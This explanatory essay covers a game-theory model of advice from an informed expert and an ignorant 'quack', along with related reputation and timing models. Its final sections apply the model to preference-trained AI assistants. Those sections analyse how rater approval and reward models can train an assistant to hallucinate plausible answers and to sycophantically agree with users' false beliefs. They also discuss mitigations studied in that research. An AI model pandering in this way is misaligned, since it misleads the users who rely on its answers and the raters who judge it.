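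These steps give the paper's main theorem. In the chooser's best equilibrium, the expert always reports the truth, the quack gives each answer with its prior probability, and the chooser favours unexpected answers when she cannot tell the advisers apart. The quack still makes up his answers, but he doesn't bias them toward what she will find easy to believe.

### Does an honest expert lose by saying something unexpected?

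In this equilibrium, an unexpected truth helps the expert. Suppose the house dates from 1900. He says so, and his answer is plausible because it is true. The quack names a random date, which is also plausible only 25% of the time, since few dates in the century are close enough to an estimate made from a house of 1900. The expert wins outright in the other 75% of cases. In the ties, he has the most unexpected answer possible and wins 83.3%:

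0.75 + 0.25 × 0.833 = 0.958

For a signal of any width, the same sum is

(1 − e/2) + (e/2)(1 − e/3) = 1 − e²/6

Now suppose the house dates from 1850. The quack's random date is plausible half the time, so the expert wins outright only half the time. In a tie, his rival always has the more unexpected date, and under the rules described above the expert wins less than half of the ties. His chance is therefore below 0.75. The exact figure follows from the symmetry between the advisers. A tie between 1850 and some other date is just as likely when 1850 is the truth and the other date is the guess as when it is the other way round. So the expert who says 1850 wins 41.7% of his ties, exactly as the quack does with the same answer:

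0.5 + 0.5 × 0.417 = 0.708

The general result for a truth at position ω on the scale from −1 to 1 is 0.708 + ω²/4. The average over all houses is 0.792.

| Date | Chance that it looks plausible as a guess | Share of ties it wins | Chance that a quack who says it wins | Chance that an honest expert wins if it is the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 50% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 70.8% |
| 1825 or 1875 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 20.8% | 77.1% |
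| 1800 or 1900 | 25% | 83.3% | 20.8% | 95.8% |

The tie-break rule accounts for half of the expert's advantage at the edge. If the chooser tossed a coin in every tie while the quack still copied the prior, the honest expert would win 75% of the time when the truth was 1850 and 87.5% when it was 1900. The rule lowers the first figure by about four percentage points and raises the second by about eight, which widens the gap from 12.5 points to 25. The other half of the gap arises because the quack finds it harder to produce a plausible rival when the truth is unusual.

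If the quack panders, the difference is larger still. Suppose the quack always says 1850 and the chooser tosses a coin when the advisers agree. An expert whose true answer is 1850 then wins only half the time, while an expert whose true answer is 1900 always wins. The quack's pandering hurts the expert whose true answer is ordinary, because an ignorant rival can give the same answer.

All of this depends on the truth never looking false to the chooser. Her estimate is imprecise, but its error has a known limit, so an honest expert's answer always falls within the range she considers possible. Suppose instead that she is wrongly sure that houses with this kind of window only appeared after 1860. An expert who truthfully said 1840 would then look like a quack and lose to a quack who said 1870. The two-answer example had a milder version of this problem, because the chooser's signal there could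 point to the wrong answer. The benchmark shows that an expert need not lose by saying something surprising, but this result assumes that the chooser's background knowledge is correct.

### What the chooser learns

The chooser becomes certain of the true date whenever the quack's date is implausible, because only the expert's is then left. This happens with probability

1 − e + e²/3 = 0.583

In the remaining 41.7% of cases, she has two dates that are equally likely to be true. If she adopts the date given by the adviser she picks, she is right half the time. Her overall chance of getting the exact date is therefore 0.583 + 0.208 = 0.792, the same as her chance of picking the expert. These chances are equal because the quack has essentially no chance of guessing the exact date when the possible answers form a continuum. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other equilibrium gives her a better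 chance of being right.

The honest equilibrium exists even if the chooser's estimate can be off by 50 years, though she then picks the expert only two thirds of the time and becomes certain of the date only one third of the time. If her estimate is never off by more than 5 years, she picks the expert 95.2% of the time and becomes certain of the date 90.3% of the time. In all these cases the quack copies the prior, which he can do without knowing how much she knows.

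The chooser's own behaviour does have to change with her knowledge. An unexpected answer at the edge of the range must win a fraction 1 − e/3 of ties, which is 66.7% when her estimate can be off by 50 years, 83.3% at 25 years and 96.7% at 5 years. A precise estimate makes every guess risky for the quack, but a guess at the edge is still about half as likely to succeed as one in the middle. Because ties also decide fewer contests when she is better informed, she has to favour the edge date more strongly when she can't tell the advisers apart.

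Hörner and Onuchic describe the advantage of a well-informed chooser as "information begets information". Two people who hear the same two advisers can end up knowing different amounts because only one of them could rule out the false answer. Yet the less informed person can gain more, depending on the measure. If a chooser's own estimate can be off by 25 years, advice reduces the average squared error of her best estimate from 156 to 36 square years, an improvement of 120. If her own estimate can be off by only 5 years, advice reduces the error from about 7.9 to 0.4, an improvement of 7.5. The better-informed chooser ends up knowing more but improves less because she had less to learn.

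### Other equilibria, and whether the chooser could do better

The honest equilibrium is the best of several. Another is the babbling equilibrium that Farrell and Rabin describe, in which the chooser ignores both advisers and so picks the expert only half the time.

Hörner and Onuchic also describe an equilibrium in between, where the expert reveals only which half of the range contains the truth. In the case of the house, he says whether it dates from before or after 1850, and the quack guesses. If the advisers disagree, the chooser sides with the one who matches her own estimate, which is on the correct side of 1850 in 87.5% of cases. If they agree, she tosses a coin. They agree half the time, so she picks the expert with probability

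0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.688

The same people with the same information can thus end up at 50%, 69% or 79%, depending on what they expect of one another. Nothing in the game guarantees the best of these outcomes, so the result shows only that honest advice is possible under these conditions.

In the honest equilibrium, the chooser picks the quack 20.8% of the time. She cannot do better by binding herself to a rule before the advisers speak, even one she would later regret. Under any rule, the quack can claim to be the expert and name a random date from the prior. In a tie, he then looks exactly like the expert, so any rule picks the wrong man half the time. Ties occur 41.7% of the time, so by imitating the expert he wins at least 20.8% of the time. She could ask each adviser whether he is the quack and promise to reward a confession, but the quack would confess only if that gave him at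 least as good a chance of winning as imitation. Since she errs whenever he wins, her error would still be at least 20.8%.

This result arises because, as long as the expert is honest, the chooser wins exactly when the quack loses. She therefore gains nothing by revealing her strategy in advance, and every equilibrium with an honest expert gives her the same 79.2% on average, even if she breaks ties differently or treats the two advisers unequally.

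The limit also applies to debates in which the advisers take turns and can answer each other, since the quack can imitate an expert there too. Letting them hear each other can even do harm. Hörner and Onuchic study a version in which one adviser, selected at random, speaks first and the other listens before answering. A quack who speaks second hears the truth and can give an answer close to it. To guard against this, the chooser picks the first speaker whenever his answer is plausible. But this helps a quack who speaks first, because he can give a moderate answer and win whenever she finds it plausible.

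They solve this version for choosers whose signal is more precise than e = 1/4. If her estimate of the date can be off by 10 years (e = 0.2), the quack wins 10% of the time when the advisers speak in turn and 9.3% when they speak at the same time. The difference is small, but it shows that letting advisers respond to one another can help the quack.

She would do much better if she could refuse both advisers. She could then ask each whether he is the expert and reject both if both say yes. The quack would gain nothing by lying, because neither of them would be chosen. This works because exactly one adviser is an expert, so two claims to expertise prove that one of them is lying. If each adviser's expertise were independent of the other's, both might be telling the truth, and she would not gain by rejecting them for agreeing. The 79.2% is therefore the best possible result for someone who must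 pick one of the two.

The even spread of dates also matters. A guess of 1900 needs to win 83.3% of its ties to be worthwhile for the quack, and the chooser can let it win that often. If very early and very late houses were rare enough, a guess at either extreme would look plausible so rarely that the quack would avoid it even if it won every tie.

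## When the quack panders and when it does not

The quack does not pander under several assumptions, one of which is that the dates are evenly spread. When Hörner and Onuchic relax these assumptions one at a time, in most cases the quack's answers move back toward the expected ones, while the expert still tells the truth.

### When the true answers cluster

Suppose the number of old houses in a town, by year built, peaks around 1850 and falls steadily to almost none at 1800 and 1900. The chooser's estimate can still be wrong by up to 25 years. A guess of 1900 now looks plausible only 16.7% of the time, which is too seldom to make it worthwhile even if it won every tie.

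In equilibrium the quack never names a date before about 1811 or after about 1889. Between those limits he names dates in proportion to their prior probability, so if houses from 1850 are twice as common as houses from 1875, he says 1850 twice as often. About 5% of houses fall outside his range, and he spreads their share over the dates inside it.

The range ends at 1889, where the tie-break rule, which favours unexpected answers, cannot favour the quack any further. With that date he already wins every tie against a date inside the range, which gives him a 27.7% chance of being chosen, the same as for any other date he uses. A later date would look plausible less often, and the chooser could not offset that by letting him win more ties.

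This benefits an expert with an unusual house. If he truthfully says 1895, he always wins, because the chooser knows a quack would not have named that date.

The quack gains very little by dropping the rare dates. He wins 27.7% of the time, and would win 27.5% if he copied the whole prior and the chooser understood this. When the dates are only mildly clustered, he drops none of them. If the number of houses falls in a straight line from 1850 to each end of the century, he starts dropping dates only once houses from 1850 are about 1.9 times as common as houses from 1900.

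### When one adviser has the better reputation

Suppose the dates are again evenly spread, but the chooser thinks there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is the expert and a 40% chance that the second is. If the first adviser is the quack, he names only dates in the middle two thirds of the century, from about 1817 to 1883, whereas the second adviser, if he is the quack, names dates from the whole century.

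The two thirds comes from dividing 0.4 by 0.6. By squeezing his guesses into two thirds of the range, the favoured quack names each date there 1.5 times as often as an expert would. This counts against him by exactly as much as his reputation counts for him:

0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5

When both advisers' dates are plausible and the quack's lies in that range, the chooser therefore finds the two equally credible and can break the tie however she likes. A guess of 1883 is plausible 38.9% of the time and wins every tie. A guess of 1900 is plausible only 25% of the time, so the quack has no reason to make it.

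The disfavoured quack has no such advantage. He wins only 4.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a favoured quack. Reputation matters just as much to an honest expert, who wins 95.1% of the time if he is favoured and 61.1% if he is not. Telling the truth doesn't make up for a poor reputation, but it is still the expert's best strategy whether or not he is favoured.

A better-informed chooser may rely on reputation even more. If her estimate is never off by more than 5 years, every guess between 1810 and 1890 is equally likely to look plausible. The favoured quack can spread his guesses over that whole range, so he names each date only 1.25 times as often as an expert would. That is too small a difference to cancel his 1.5 to 1 advantage in reputation, so she picks the favoured adviser whenever his date is plausible. A disfavoured quack never wins, and a disfavoured expert wins only when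 his rival's date is implausible, which happens 90% of the time.

### When the chooser can rule nothing out

So far, the chooser has used the estimate as a pass-or-fail test, but background knowledge is rarely that clear-cut. Suppose instead that small errors in the estimate are more likely than large ones and that an error of any size is possible, as with a bell curve.

The two advisers are now almost never exactly tied in credibility, so the chooser will favour an unexpected answer only if she has a reason to.

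She distrusts dates near 1850 because the quack panders. If he copied the prior, she would pick whichever date was closer to her estimate. Dates near 1850 are closer on average, so he would start to name them more often. But the more he did so, the more she would distrust them. In equilibrium, her distrust exactly offsets their better chance of being close to her estimate.

If one adviser says 1850 and the other says 1880, she picks the one who said 1880 when her estimate is 1865, exactly halfway, and the one who said 1850 when her estimate is 1850.

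Hörner and Onuchic prove that the quack still uses every answer, but the more unexpected an answer is, the less often he gives it compared with an honest expert. His pandering is limited, in that his answers are always more spread out than the beliefs of a chooser whose own estimate fell exactly in the middle.

A quack who drops answers never gives a very surprising one, so a very surprising answer proves that the speaker is the expert. If the quack reweights answers instead, he will occasionally give a very surprising one too, so such an answer is evidence that the speaker is the expert but not proof. The quack in the two-answer example was reweighting, because he said A too often but sometimes said B.

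### One adviser and a fixed alternative

A chooser with only one adviser must judge whether his answer is good enough without another to compare it with. If her standards are high, the quack may overuse unexpected answers rather than expected ones.

Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be an expert or a quack, and the chooser can replace him. The dates are evenly spread, and her estimate can again be off by 25 years. If a replacement also has a 50% chance of being an expert, she mainly wants to avoid an obvious fake. The quack then keeps to dates between 1825 and 1875, which are the least likely to expose him.

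If the alternative has a 70% chance of being an expert, a plausible answer may not be enough for her to keep the adviser. Suppose the quack copies the prior. When the adviser's date fits an estimate of 1850, the chance that he is an expert rises from 50% to 67%, which is still below 70%, so she turns him away. When it fits an estimate of 1900, the chance rises to 80%, which is enough. The 1900 estimate raises the chance more because she seldom arrives at it for a house chosen at random, so a blind guess is less likely to fit it.

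An adviser who said 1850 would therefore never get the job, while a quack who said 1900 would get it about 18% of the time. The quack shifts toward more extreme dates until moderate ones become credible again, and so names some unexpected dates more often than an expert does. The expert still reports the truth in the equilibria that Hörner and Onuchic construct for this case.

### What the expert has to know

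So far, the expert has known the exact answer and the quack has known nothing. Honest advice is still possible when both have imperfect evidence, but only if the relationship between their evidence meets a certain condition.

Suppose the expert has read a deed whose date may be wrong, and the quack has heard a neighbour's account of the same deed. The neighbour may have lost or scrambled some of its contents, but he has added no information about the house. Hörner and Onuchic prove that in this case there is an equilibrium in which the expert reports exactly what he read. Ottaviani and Sørensen's analyst shaded his imperfect evidence toward the prior, but here the way the chooser picks removes the expert's reason to do so.

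The proof compares the expert with the quack, as before:

1. Suppose the deed says 1880, and the expert considers saying 1870 instead.
2. Consider the occasions on which the quack says 1880, given what he has heard. He cannot gain on average by switching to 1870 on those occasions, or he would already have done so.
3. The expert's gain from the same switch is never larger than the quack's average gain.
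4. The expert therefore cannot gain by lying.

The third step relies on the condition that, given the date in the deed, the neighbour's account carries no further information about the true date, and therefore none about the chooser's estimate.

Suppose the quack has examined the roof timbers instead. The timbers are a poorer guide than the deed, but their errors are independent of the deed's. If the date on the deed is 1880 and the timbers suggest 1860, the house is probably somewhat older than the deed alone would indicate, and the chooser's estimate is likely to be earlier too. The quack therefore has evidence the expert lacks about what she will find plausible, so the comparison in the third step fails.

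Hörner and Onuchic's argument no longer guarantees the expert's honesty in this situation, though they don't show that he would lie. The guarantee requires the expert to know everything relevant that the rival knows, not just to have better evidence. The theorem also leaves open what a partly informed quack will say, including whether he panders.

An expert also has more reason to misreport if the other adviser might be an expert too. Suppose two experts both know that a house dates from 1890. If both say so, each wins half the time. But under the rule that rewards the more unexpected of two plausible dates, one could say 1891 instead and win about 75% of the time. An earlier version of the paper raises this problem and leaves open whether a smoother rule would solve it.

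### Advisers who want to be hired again

Quacks behave similarly in other models where the chooser later learns something about the truth. *Reputation, Cheap Talk and Delegation* (Sanyal and Sengupta, 2005) describes a farmer who consults a hydrologist about whether to drill a well. Some hydrologists have imperfect evidence and others have none, and all want her to hire them again. She finds out whether there was water only if she drills.

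In the only equilibrium where the advice is useful, the informed hydrologist reports his evidence honestly. The quack recommends drilling exactly as often as the farmer expects an informed hydrologist to. If p is her prior probability of water and q is the accuracy of an informed hydrologist's evidence, that frequency is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.8. A farmer who thinks there is a 60% chance of water hears "drill" from the quack 56% of the time. Her neighbour, who thinks the chance is 40%, hears it 44% of the time, even if the ground under both farms is the same. The quack does not pander by the measure used so far, since he says "drill" as often as each farmer expects an honest adviser to say it. Yet his advice changes with the listener's opinion, whereas an informed hydrologist's would not. A single farmer would struggle to notice this, but someone who compared the advice given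 to both might.

The quack is tempted to advise against drilling, because nobody can then prove him wrong. The farmer removes the temptation by rehiring only some of the hydrologists who give that advice. Choosing how many to rehire gives her the same kind of discretion as a tie-break rule. If drilling and not drilling both revealed whether there was water, she would lose that discretion, and Sanyal and Sengupta find that she could then get no useful advice.

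Quacks also reduce the number of people advice can help. Suppose a dry well costs as much as a successful one gains, and half of all hydrologists are quacks. Then only farmers who put the chance of water between one third and two thirds can use the advice, because a farmer with a stronger opinion would do the same thing whatever the hydrologist said. Without quacks, the range would be one fifth to four fifths.

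If the well is for the whole village, a farmer who puts the chance of water at 60% does best to send someone who puts it at about two thirds to consult the hydrologist. The quack will recommend drilling to that person 60% of the time instead of 56%. The farmer prefers this because she would rather drill if the hydrologist knows nothing, so she is in effect using the quack's habit of playing to his client.

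### Quacks who choose when to speak

A quack can also imitate an expert's timing. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who may predict an event early, predict it late or say nothing. An expert may learn the outcome at either stage and announces it immediately. A quack never learns anything, but he has to use every option some of the time. If only experts spoke early, for example, an early prediction would prove expertise and every quack would want to make one.

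In the two-stage example, the event has two equally likely outcomes, so neither prediction is the expected one. Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of learning the outcome at the early stage and, if he doesn't, a 50% chance at the late one, and that an analyst's reward rises with the square of the odds that he is an expert. The quack then speaks early about 52% of the time and, if he has stayed silent, speaks late about 59% of the time. Overall, he makes a prediction in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the expert.

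Because quacks speak too often, a prediction slightly lowers the analyst's reputation until the outcome is known, and silence raises it. If he began with a 50% chance of being an expert, an early prediction lowers that to 49%, and silence raises it to 51%. Once the outcome is known, a correct early prediction raises it to 66%, and a correct late one to 64%. Early predictions are also more reliable than late ones because experts make a larger share of them.

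This pattern requires a large premium for a top reputation. Without one, the quack would keep quiet and look respectable rather than risk being proved wrong, and Smirnov and Starkov show that predictions then cannot be spread over both stages.

| Condition | What the quack does | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: evenly spread answers, equal reputations, pass-or-fail estimate | Copies the prior | Tells the truth |
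| True answers cluster strongly around the expected one | Drops the most unexpected answers and copies the prior among the rest | Tells the truth |
| One adviser has a better reputation | Keeps to moderate answers if favoured; copies the prior if disfavoured | Tells the truth |
| The chooser's errors are smooth and no answer is impossible | Uses every answer, but moderate ones too often | Tells the truth |
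| One adviser against a weak alternative | Keeps to moderate answers | Tells the truth |
| One adviser against a strong alternative | Overuses some unexpected answers | Tells the truth |
| The quack has a degraded copy of the expert's evidence | No general pattern known | Reports his evidence truthfully |
| The advisers' evidence has independent errors | No general pattern known | No proof that he tells the truth |
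| Both advisers may be experts | No general pattern known | May exaggerate slightly to avoid a tie |
| The client may rehire the adviser (Sanyal and Sengupta) | Gives each answer as often as the client expects from an informed adviser | Tells the truth if the client's prior is moderate |
| The adviser chooses when to speak (Smirnov and Starkov) | Makes predictions too often | Tells the truth as soon as he knows it |

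## From the model to assistants trained on approval

In Hörner and Onuchic's application of their model to AI, the expert is a system with the source that a question requires, the quack is a system without it, and the chooser is a human rater who compares their answers. If the question is when a particular house was built, the expert might search the land registry, while the quack can only name a believable date. The main theorem implies that such comparisons can keep the expert truthful, and that the quack need not pander if undecided raters favour the less expected answer.

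The same reading gives a theory of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. In the model, only the system without the source produces them. In the benchmark, they follow the same distribution as true answers, so a list of made-up dates would look like a list of real ones. They bunch around safe answers when the true answers cluster or when the system has the better reputation. A famous assistant with no access to the registry should therefore err more cautiously than an unknown one. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing this by varying the subject of the questions, or what raters know about the system, and checking whether the errors move toward what raters already believed.

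Carrying the result over to real assistants takes six premises.

### 1. Raters try to pick the better-informed answer

The chooser in Hörner and Onuchic's game wants only to find the expert, whereas a rater may prefer the more pleasant answer. The company employing her may not even have asked her to judge which system knows more. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), distinguishes three jobs that a company can give its raters. They can apply the company's own standards, provide evidence about some fact, or decide, as representatives of the public, what the assistant should say. The chooser is closest to the rater who provides evidence. If raters have the authority to decide, preferring an agreeable answer is not a mistake.

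Raters who do look for the better-informed answer can still rely on the wrong signs. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers by assistants with web search. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. In a statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with approval almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). A system that has found nothing useful can therefore still look well informed.

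But a preference for length or layout does limited damage if it is unrelated to which answer is true. In the benchmark, the chooser picks the expert 79.2% of the time. If half of all votes depended on layout alone, and neither system had the better layout, that figure would fall to 64.6%, and honesty would still be the expert's best strategy. In *Search Arena*, users' preference for longer answers was less than half as strong when they wanted a fact looked up. Experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

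A preference for agreement does more harm because it rewards an answer for its content. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier evidence that raters have this preference even when the answers are otherwise equally good.

### 2. Undecided raters favour the less expected answer

A rater who cannot decide between two answers loses nothing by tossing a coin, so she has no particular reason to favour the less expected one. But if raters break ties this way, an ungrounded assistant (one without the source) learns to pander.

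The teaching goes through the reward model, which learns to predict raters' votes. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score r and turns the scores into a chance of winning:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the votes as closely as possible. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 2 points wins 88% of the time.

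Suppose an assistant without the registry writes both answers, so that a and b are two guesses. If only one guess fits the rater's estimate, she picks it. If both fit or neither does, she tosses a coin. Adding up these cases gives

P(a beats b) = 0.5 + [P(a plausible) − P(b plausible)] / 2

In the benchmark, 1850 looks plausible 50% of the time and 1900 looks plausible 25% of the time, so 1850 beats 1900 in 62.5% of comparisons. If these were the only two dates, the reward model would score 1850 higher by ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51.

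With a longer list of dates, the win rates no longer fit the formula exactly, but the reward model still ranks the dates by plausibility. This follows from a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) about votes that depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's private estimate. With unlimited votes on randomly paired answers, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, counting an undecided rater as half a vote for each side. Against a random date, 1850 wins 54.2% of the time and 1900 wins 41.7%, so the reward model ranks 1850 higher.

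If the reward model had thousands of votes about one house, it would learn that the true date wins most often. But it usually has to score answers to new questions. Without the registry, it can only learn which kinds of date tend to win.

The assistant then learns from these scores. The standard training objective rewards high scores but penalises the assistant for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal solution is

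new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. In the two-answer example, a guess of A beats a guess of B in 62% of comparisons. Suppose an ignorant assistant starts out saying A 70% of the time, which is how often A is right. Training with β = 1 raises this to about 79%, and training with β = 10 raises it to 99.7%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a similar example, in which 80% of people prefer one of two answers. At the same strength, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

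Averaging many coin tosses therefore makes the quack pander, as does tying an adviser's reward to the chooser's belief in his expertise.

Real raters may be worse than a coin flip. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters systematically favour familiar text, which is roughly the opposite of the tie-break rule. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often give an answer without having a real preference. It found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions and so would not average out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. Those verdicts concern values, and raters may behave differently when they are unsure about a fact.

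If raters do not favour unexpected answers, the company can build a premium for them into the reward. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried something close to this on true/false questions in which the user pressed a view. For each question, they sampled a group of responses from one model, each containing an answer and a prediction of the group's answers. The reward, which economists call the Bayesian Truth Serum, favours answers that are more common than predicted. For example, "false" earns a bonus if 30% of the answers are "false" and the prediction was 20%.

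The training used neither human votes nor correct answers. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four such scoring rules. Two of them give a larger reward for rarer answers, and only those two reduced sycophancy. The researchers conjecture that the extra reward caused the reduction, though they tested this on only one dataset. The extra reward also differs from the tie-break rule, because it applies to every answer and depends on what the model tends to say, not on what a rater finds plausible.

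### 3. Training finds the equilibrium strategy

In the game, if a quack says 1850 too often, the chooser learns to distrust that answer. In preference training, the reward model typically stays fixed while the assistant learns from it. If the reward model scores 1850 too highly, the assistant can keep giving that answer without losing reward. Raters can correct this only if the company collects new votes on the new answers and the raters notice the overuse of 1850.

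Learning may not settle down, even when the listener adjusts at once. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced the adviser in a standard cheap-talk game with a simple reinforcement-learning program. The program is given the answer, tries out messages and repeats those that earn higher rewards. The listener always knows how the program currently chooses its messages and responds as well as she can. If the same decision is best for both, the program learns to communicate even when its messages mean nothing at first. In the main example, any stable outcome gives them at least 98% of what they could gain from full disclosure.

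If the program's goal is for the listener to choose a higher number than is good for her, no stable outcome exists. In simulations, the program kept inflating its messages over part of the range and she kept adjusting. She still learned a lot, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the original game. A quack who panders and a chooser who learns to distrust him might keep adjusting to each other in a similar way, but the program in this experiment is always informed and its payoff depends on the decision. The result therefore shows only that learning can fail to reach equilibrium and still produce useful advice.

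If raters break ties so that every guess earns the same average score, the factor exp(β × score) is the same for every date and cancels out, so training leaves the assistant's initial habits unchanged. An assistant that had learned from ordinary text how old houses tend to be might already guess dates in roughly the right proportions, which is all that the equilibrium requires of a quack. If it started with different proportions, training would not correct them.

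### 4. The system can tell whether it is informed

The advisers in Hörner and Onuchic's model know which of them is the expert, but a chatbot that answers from memory may have no reliable way to distinguish a date it learned from one it made up.

In the benchmark, an assistant that draws its answer at random from its own beliefs plays both the informed and the uninformed adviser correctly. If it has seen the deeds, it is certain of one date and gives it. If it hasn't, its beliefs match the prior, so it names each date with its prior probability. Mytsyk and colleagues similarly treat a model's answers as samples from the belief it acquired in training.

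An assistant's self-knowledge matters more when raters reward pandering. An assistant that recognises its own ignorance can learn to give safe answers only when it has to guess, while one that doesn't may give them to every question, including those it could have answered correctly. In the game, the expert stays honest because his incentives differ from the quack's, and an assistant that cannot tell which role it is in cannot respond to that difference. Mytsyk and colleagues note that models can partly anticipate their own behaviour, so the game's premise that advisers know their role may hold to some degree.

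### 5. Two systems compete

In the game, exactly one adviser is an expert, and only one can win. In training, the same model usually writes both answers, so it may be an expert both times or a quack both times, depending on the question. When the model doesn't know the answer, the rater has no truthful answer to pick. When it does know, both answers should be the same, and extra reward for unexpected answers would favor a slight exaggeration, as it can in a version of the game with two experts.

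Miroyan and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the game. On a general chat site, users compared 544 pairs of answers from the same model with and without web search, with citations hidden. They declared a tie in 45% of cases, preferred the version with search in 26%, and preferred the version without it in 28%. Many of these questions did not require a search, so neither version was uninformed on those. On questions that asked for a fact, users significantly favoured the version with search. On the site for search questions, users compared the version without search with several models that had it. They preferred the model with search in 40% of 315 comparisons and the one without in 29%. Excluding ties, they preferred the model with search 58% of the time. That is well below the benchmark's 79.2%, but the version without search could answer many of the questions from its training.

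A single reward model can also undo the effect of the tie-break rule, because it scores an answer the same way regardless of who wrote it. Suppose it is trained on contests between the true date of a house and a random guess, without labels showing which is which. If raters break ties by tossing a coin, 1900 wins 87.5% of the time when it is the truth and 12.5% when it is a guess, while 1850 wins 75% and 25% of the time, respectively. Each date wins half of its contests overall, so the results give the reward model no basis for scoring one above the other.

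If raters follow the tie-break rule instead, every guess wins 20.8% of the time, as Hörner and Onuchic intend. But a correct answer wins more often when it is an unusual date, so overall 1900 wins 58.3% of its contests and 1850 wins 45.8%. The reward model learns to score unusual dates higher, and an assistant that has to guess will start to give them more often. The rule has its intended effect only if the reward model can recognise answers based on a source and score them separately.

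Competition can occur without a second company's product. Mytsyk and colleagues made one model's responses compete with one another, and the reward still changed the model's behaviour in the direction they had predicted for separate players. Competition also occurs in practice when a company decides which version to release or a user decides which assistant to keep.

When a user consults only one assistant, a different model may fit better. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes an AI that is paid whenever the user delegates a task to it, whatever the result. Only concern for its reputation restrains it. Its situation is more like that of the hydrologist who hopes the farmer will hire him again than that of an adviser competing with a rival.

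### 6. The system does not see the rater's private signal

Users often tell an assistant what they think before it answers. Someone might write that the house looks to her like it dates from 1870 and ask when it was built. The assistant then knows her estimate, which neither adviser in the game sees.

Hörner and Onuchic do not analyse this case, but their model has a clear implication. Her estimate is off by at most 25 years, so the true date lies between 1845 and 1895, and every date in that range is equally likely. The quack can pick a date from the range at random. The expert gives the true date, which from the user's point of view is also a random date from the range. Both answers always look plausible, and for any two dates a and b,

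P(expert says a and quack says b) = P(expert says b and quack says a)

She cannot tell the advisers apart, so she picks the expert 50% of the time whatever rule she uses. If she kept her estimate private, she would pick the expert 79.2% of the time on average.

The argument does not require the dates to be evenly spread or the test to be pass-or-fail. Whatever view the user states, the quack can choose among the answers that view leaves plausible, giving each one as often as it would be true. If she has no other evidence, she does no better than chance at telling him from an informed adviser.

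Knowledgeable users lose the most by stating their estimates. Stating an estimate that can be off by 50 years lowers a user's chance of picking the expert from 66.7% to 50%, while stating one that can be off by only 5 years lowers it from 95.2% to 50%. In each case, her chance of ending up with the exact date falls by the same amount as her chance of picking the expert.

The user who said 1870 still learns something, because one of the two dates she hears is correct. The average squared error of her best guess falls from 208 to 104 square years, but it would have fallen to 52 if she had kept quiet.

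This quack, like the hydrologist who has no evidence, does not pander by the measure used so far, but his answer still follows the user's opinion. If another user looked at the same house and suggested 1840, the quack would give a date between 1815 and 1865.

The expert also loses his incentive to be honest. If the user decides by tossing a coin, the expert wins half of his contests with any date between 1845 and 1895. The truth wins only as often as a lie, so training on the votes no longer teaches an assistant to prefer it.

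An honest expert loses votes if some users are wrong. Suppose one user in five has misread the style of the house, so that the range of dates she considers possible excludes the true one. The honest expert loses to the quack every time with these users and wins only 40% of his contests overall. He could bring this back to 50% by telling them a date they would accept. An informed assistant that has read the user's opinion therefore has an incentive to pander that it did not have in the benchmark.

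A user can state a view without revealing everything she knows. Suppose she knows the date to within 5 years but says only that the house was built between 1845 and 1895. She and the advisers are then playing the original game over 50 years instead of 100, and she still picks the expert 90.7% of the time. Stating her exact estimate would make it harder to pick the expert, because she would have nothing left to check the answers against.

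The rater may also be someone other than the user who asked the question. A paid rater who reads someone else's remark about 1870 has knowledge of her own that the assistant has not seen. That protection against pandering is missing when users rate the answers to their own questions, as they do in *Search Arena* and with thumbs-up buttons.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and work out when training makes an assistant agree with the user more often.

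Let p be the probability that the assistant agrees with the user before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(β × score) over its agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over answers that correct the user. With the ideal solution given earlier, the probability of agreement changes by

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / [pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀]

Agreement therefore increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If training optimizes only weakly for the score, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average score. If training optimizes strongly, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the related point that errors in combining raters' votes can look minor in the reward model but become large in the trained assistant.

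The factor p(1 − p) matters for the difference between experts and quacks because it is close to zero when the assistant is sure of its own answer, whatever the user thinks, and largest when the assistant is undecided. Suppose M₁ is four times M₀. An ignorant assistant that agreed with a false claim half the time would then agree 80% of the time, while an informed one that agreed 1% of the time would agree 3.9% of the time. Knowledge gives the assistant only limited protection, though. If M₁ is a hundred times M₀, the ignorant assistant agrees 99% of the time and the informed one about 50%.

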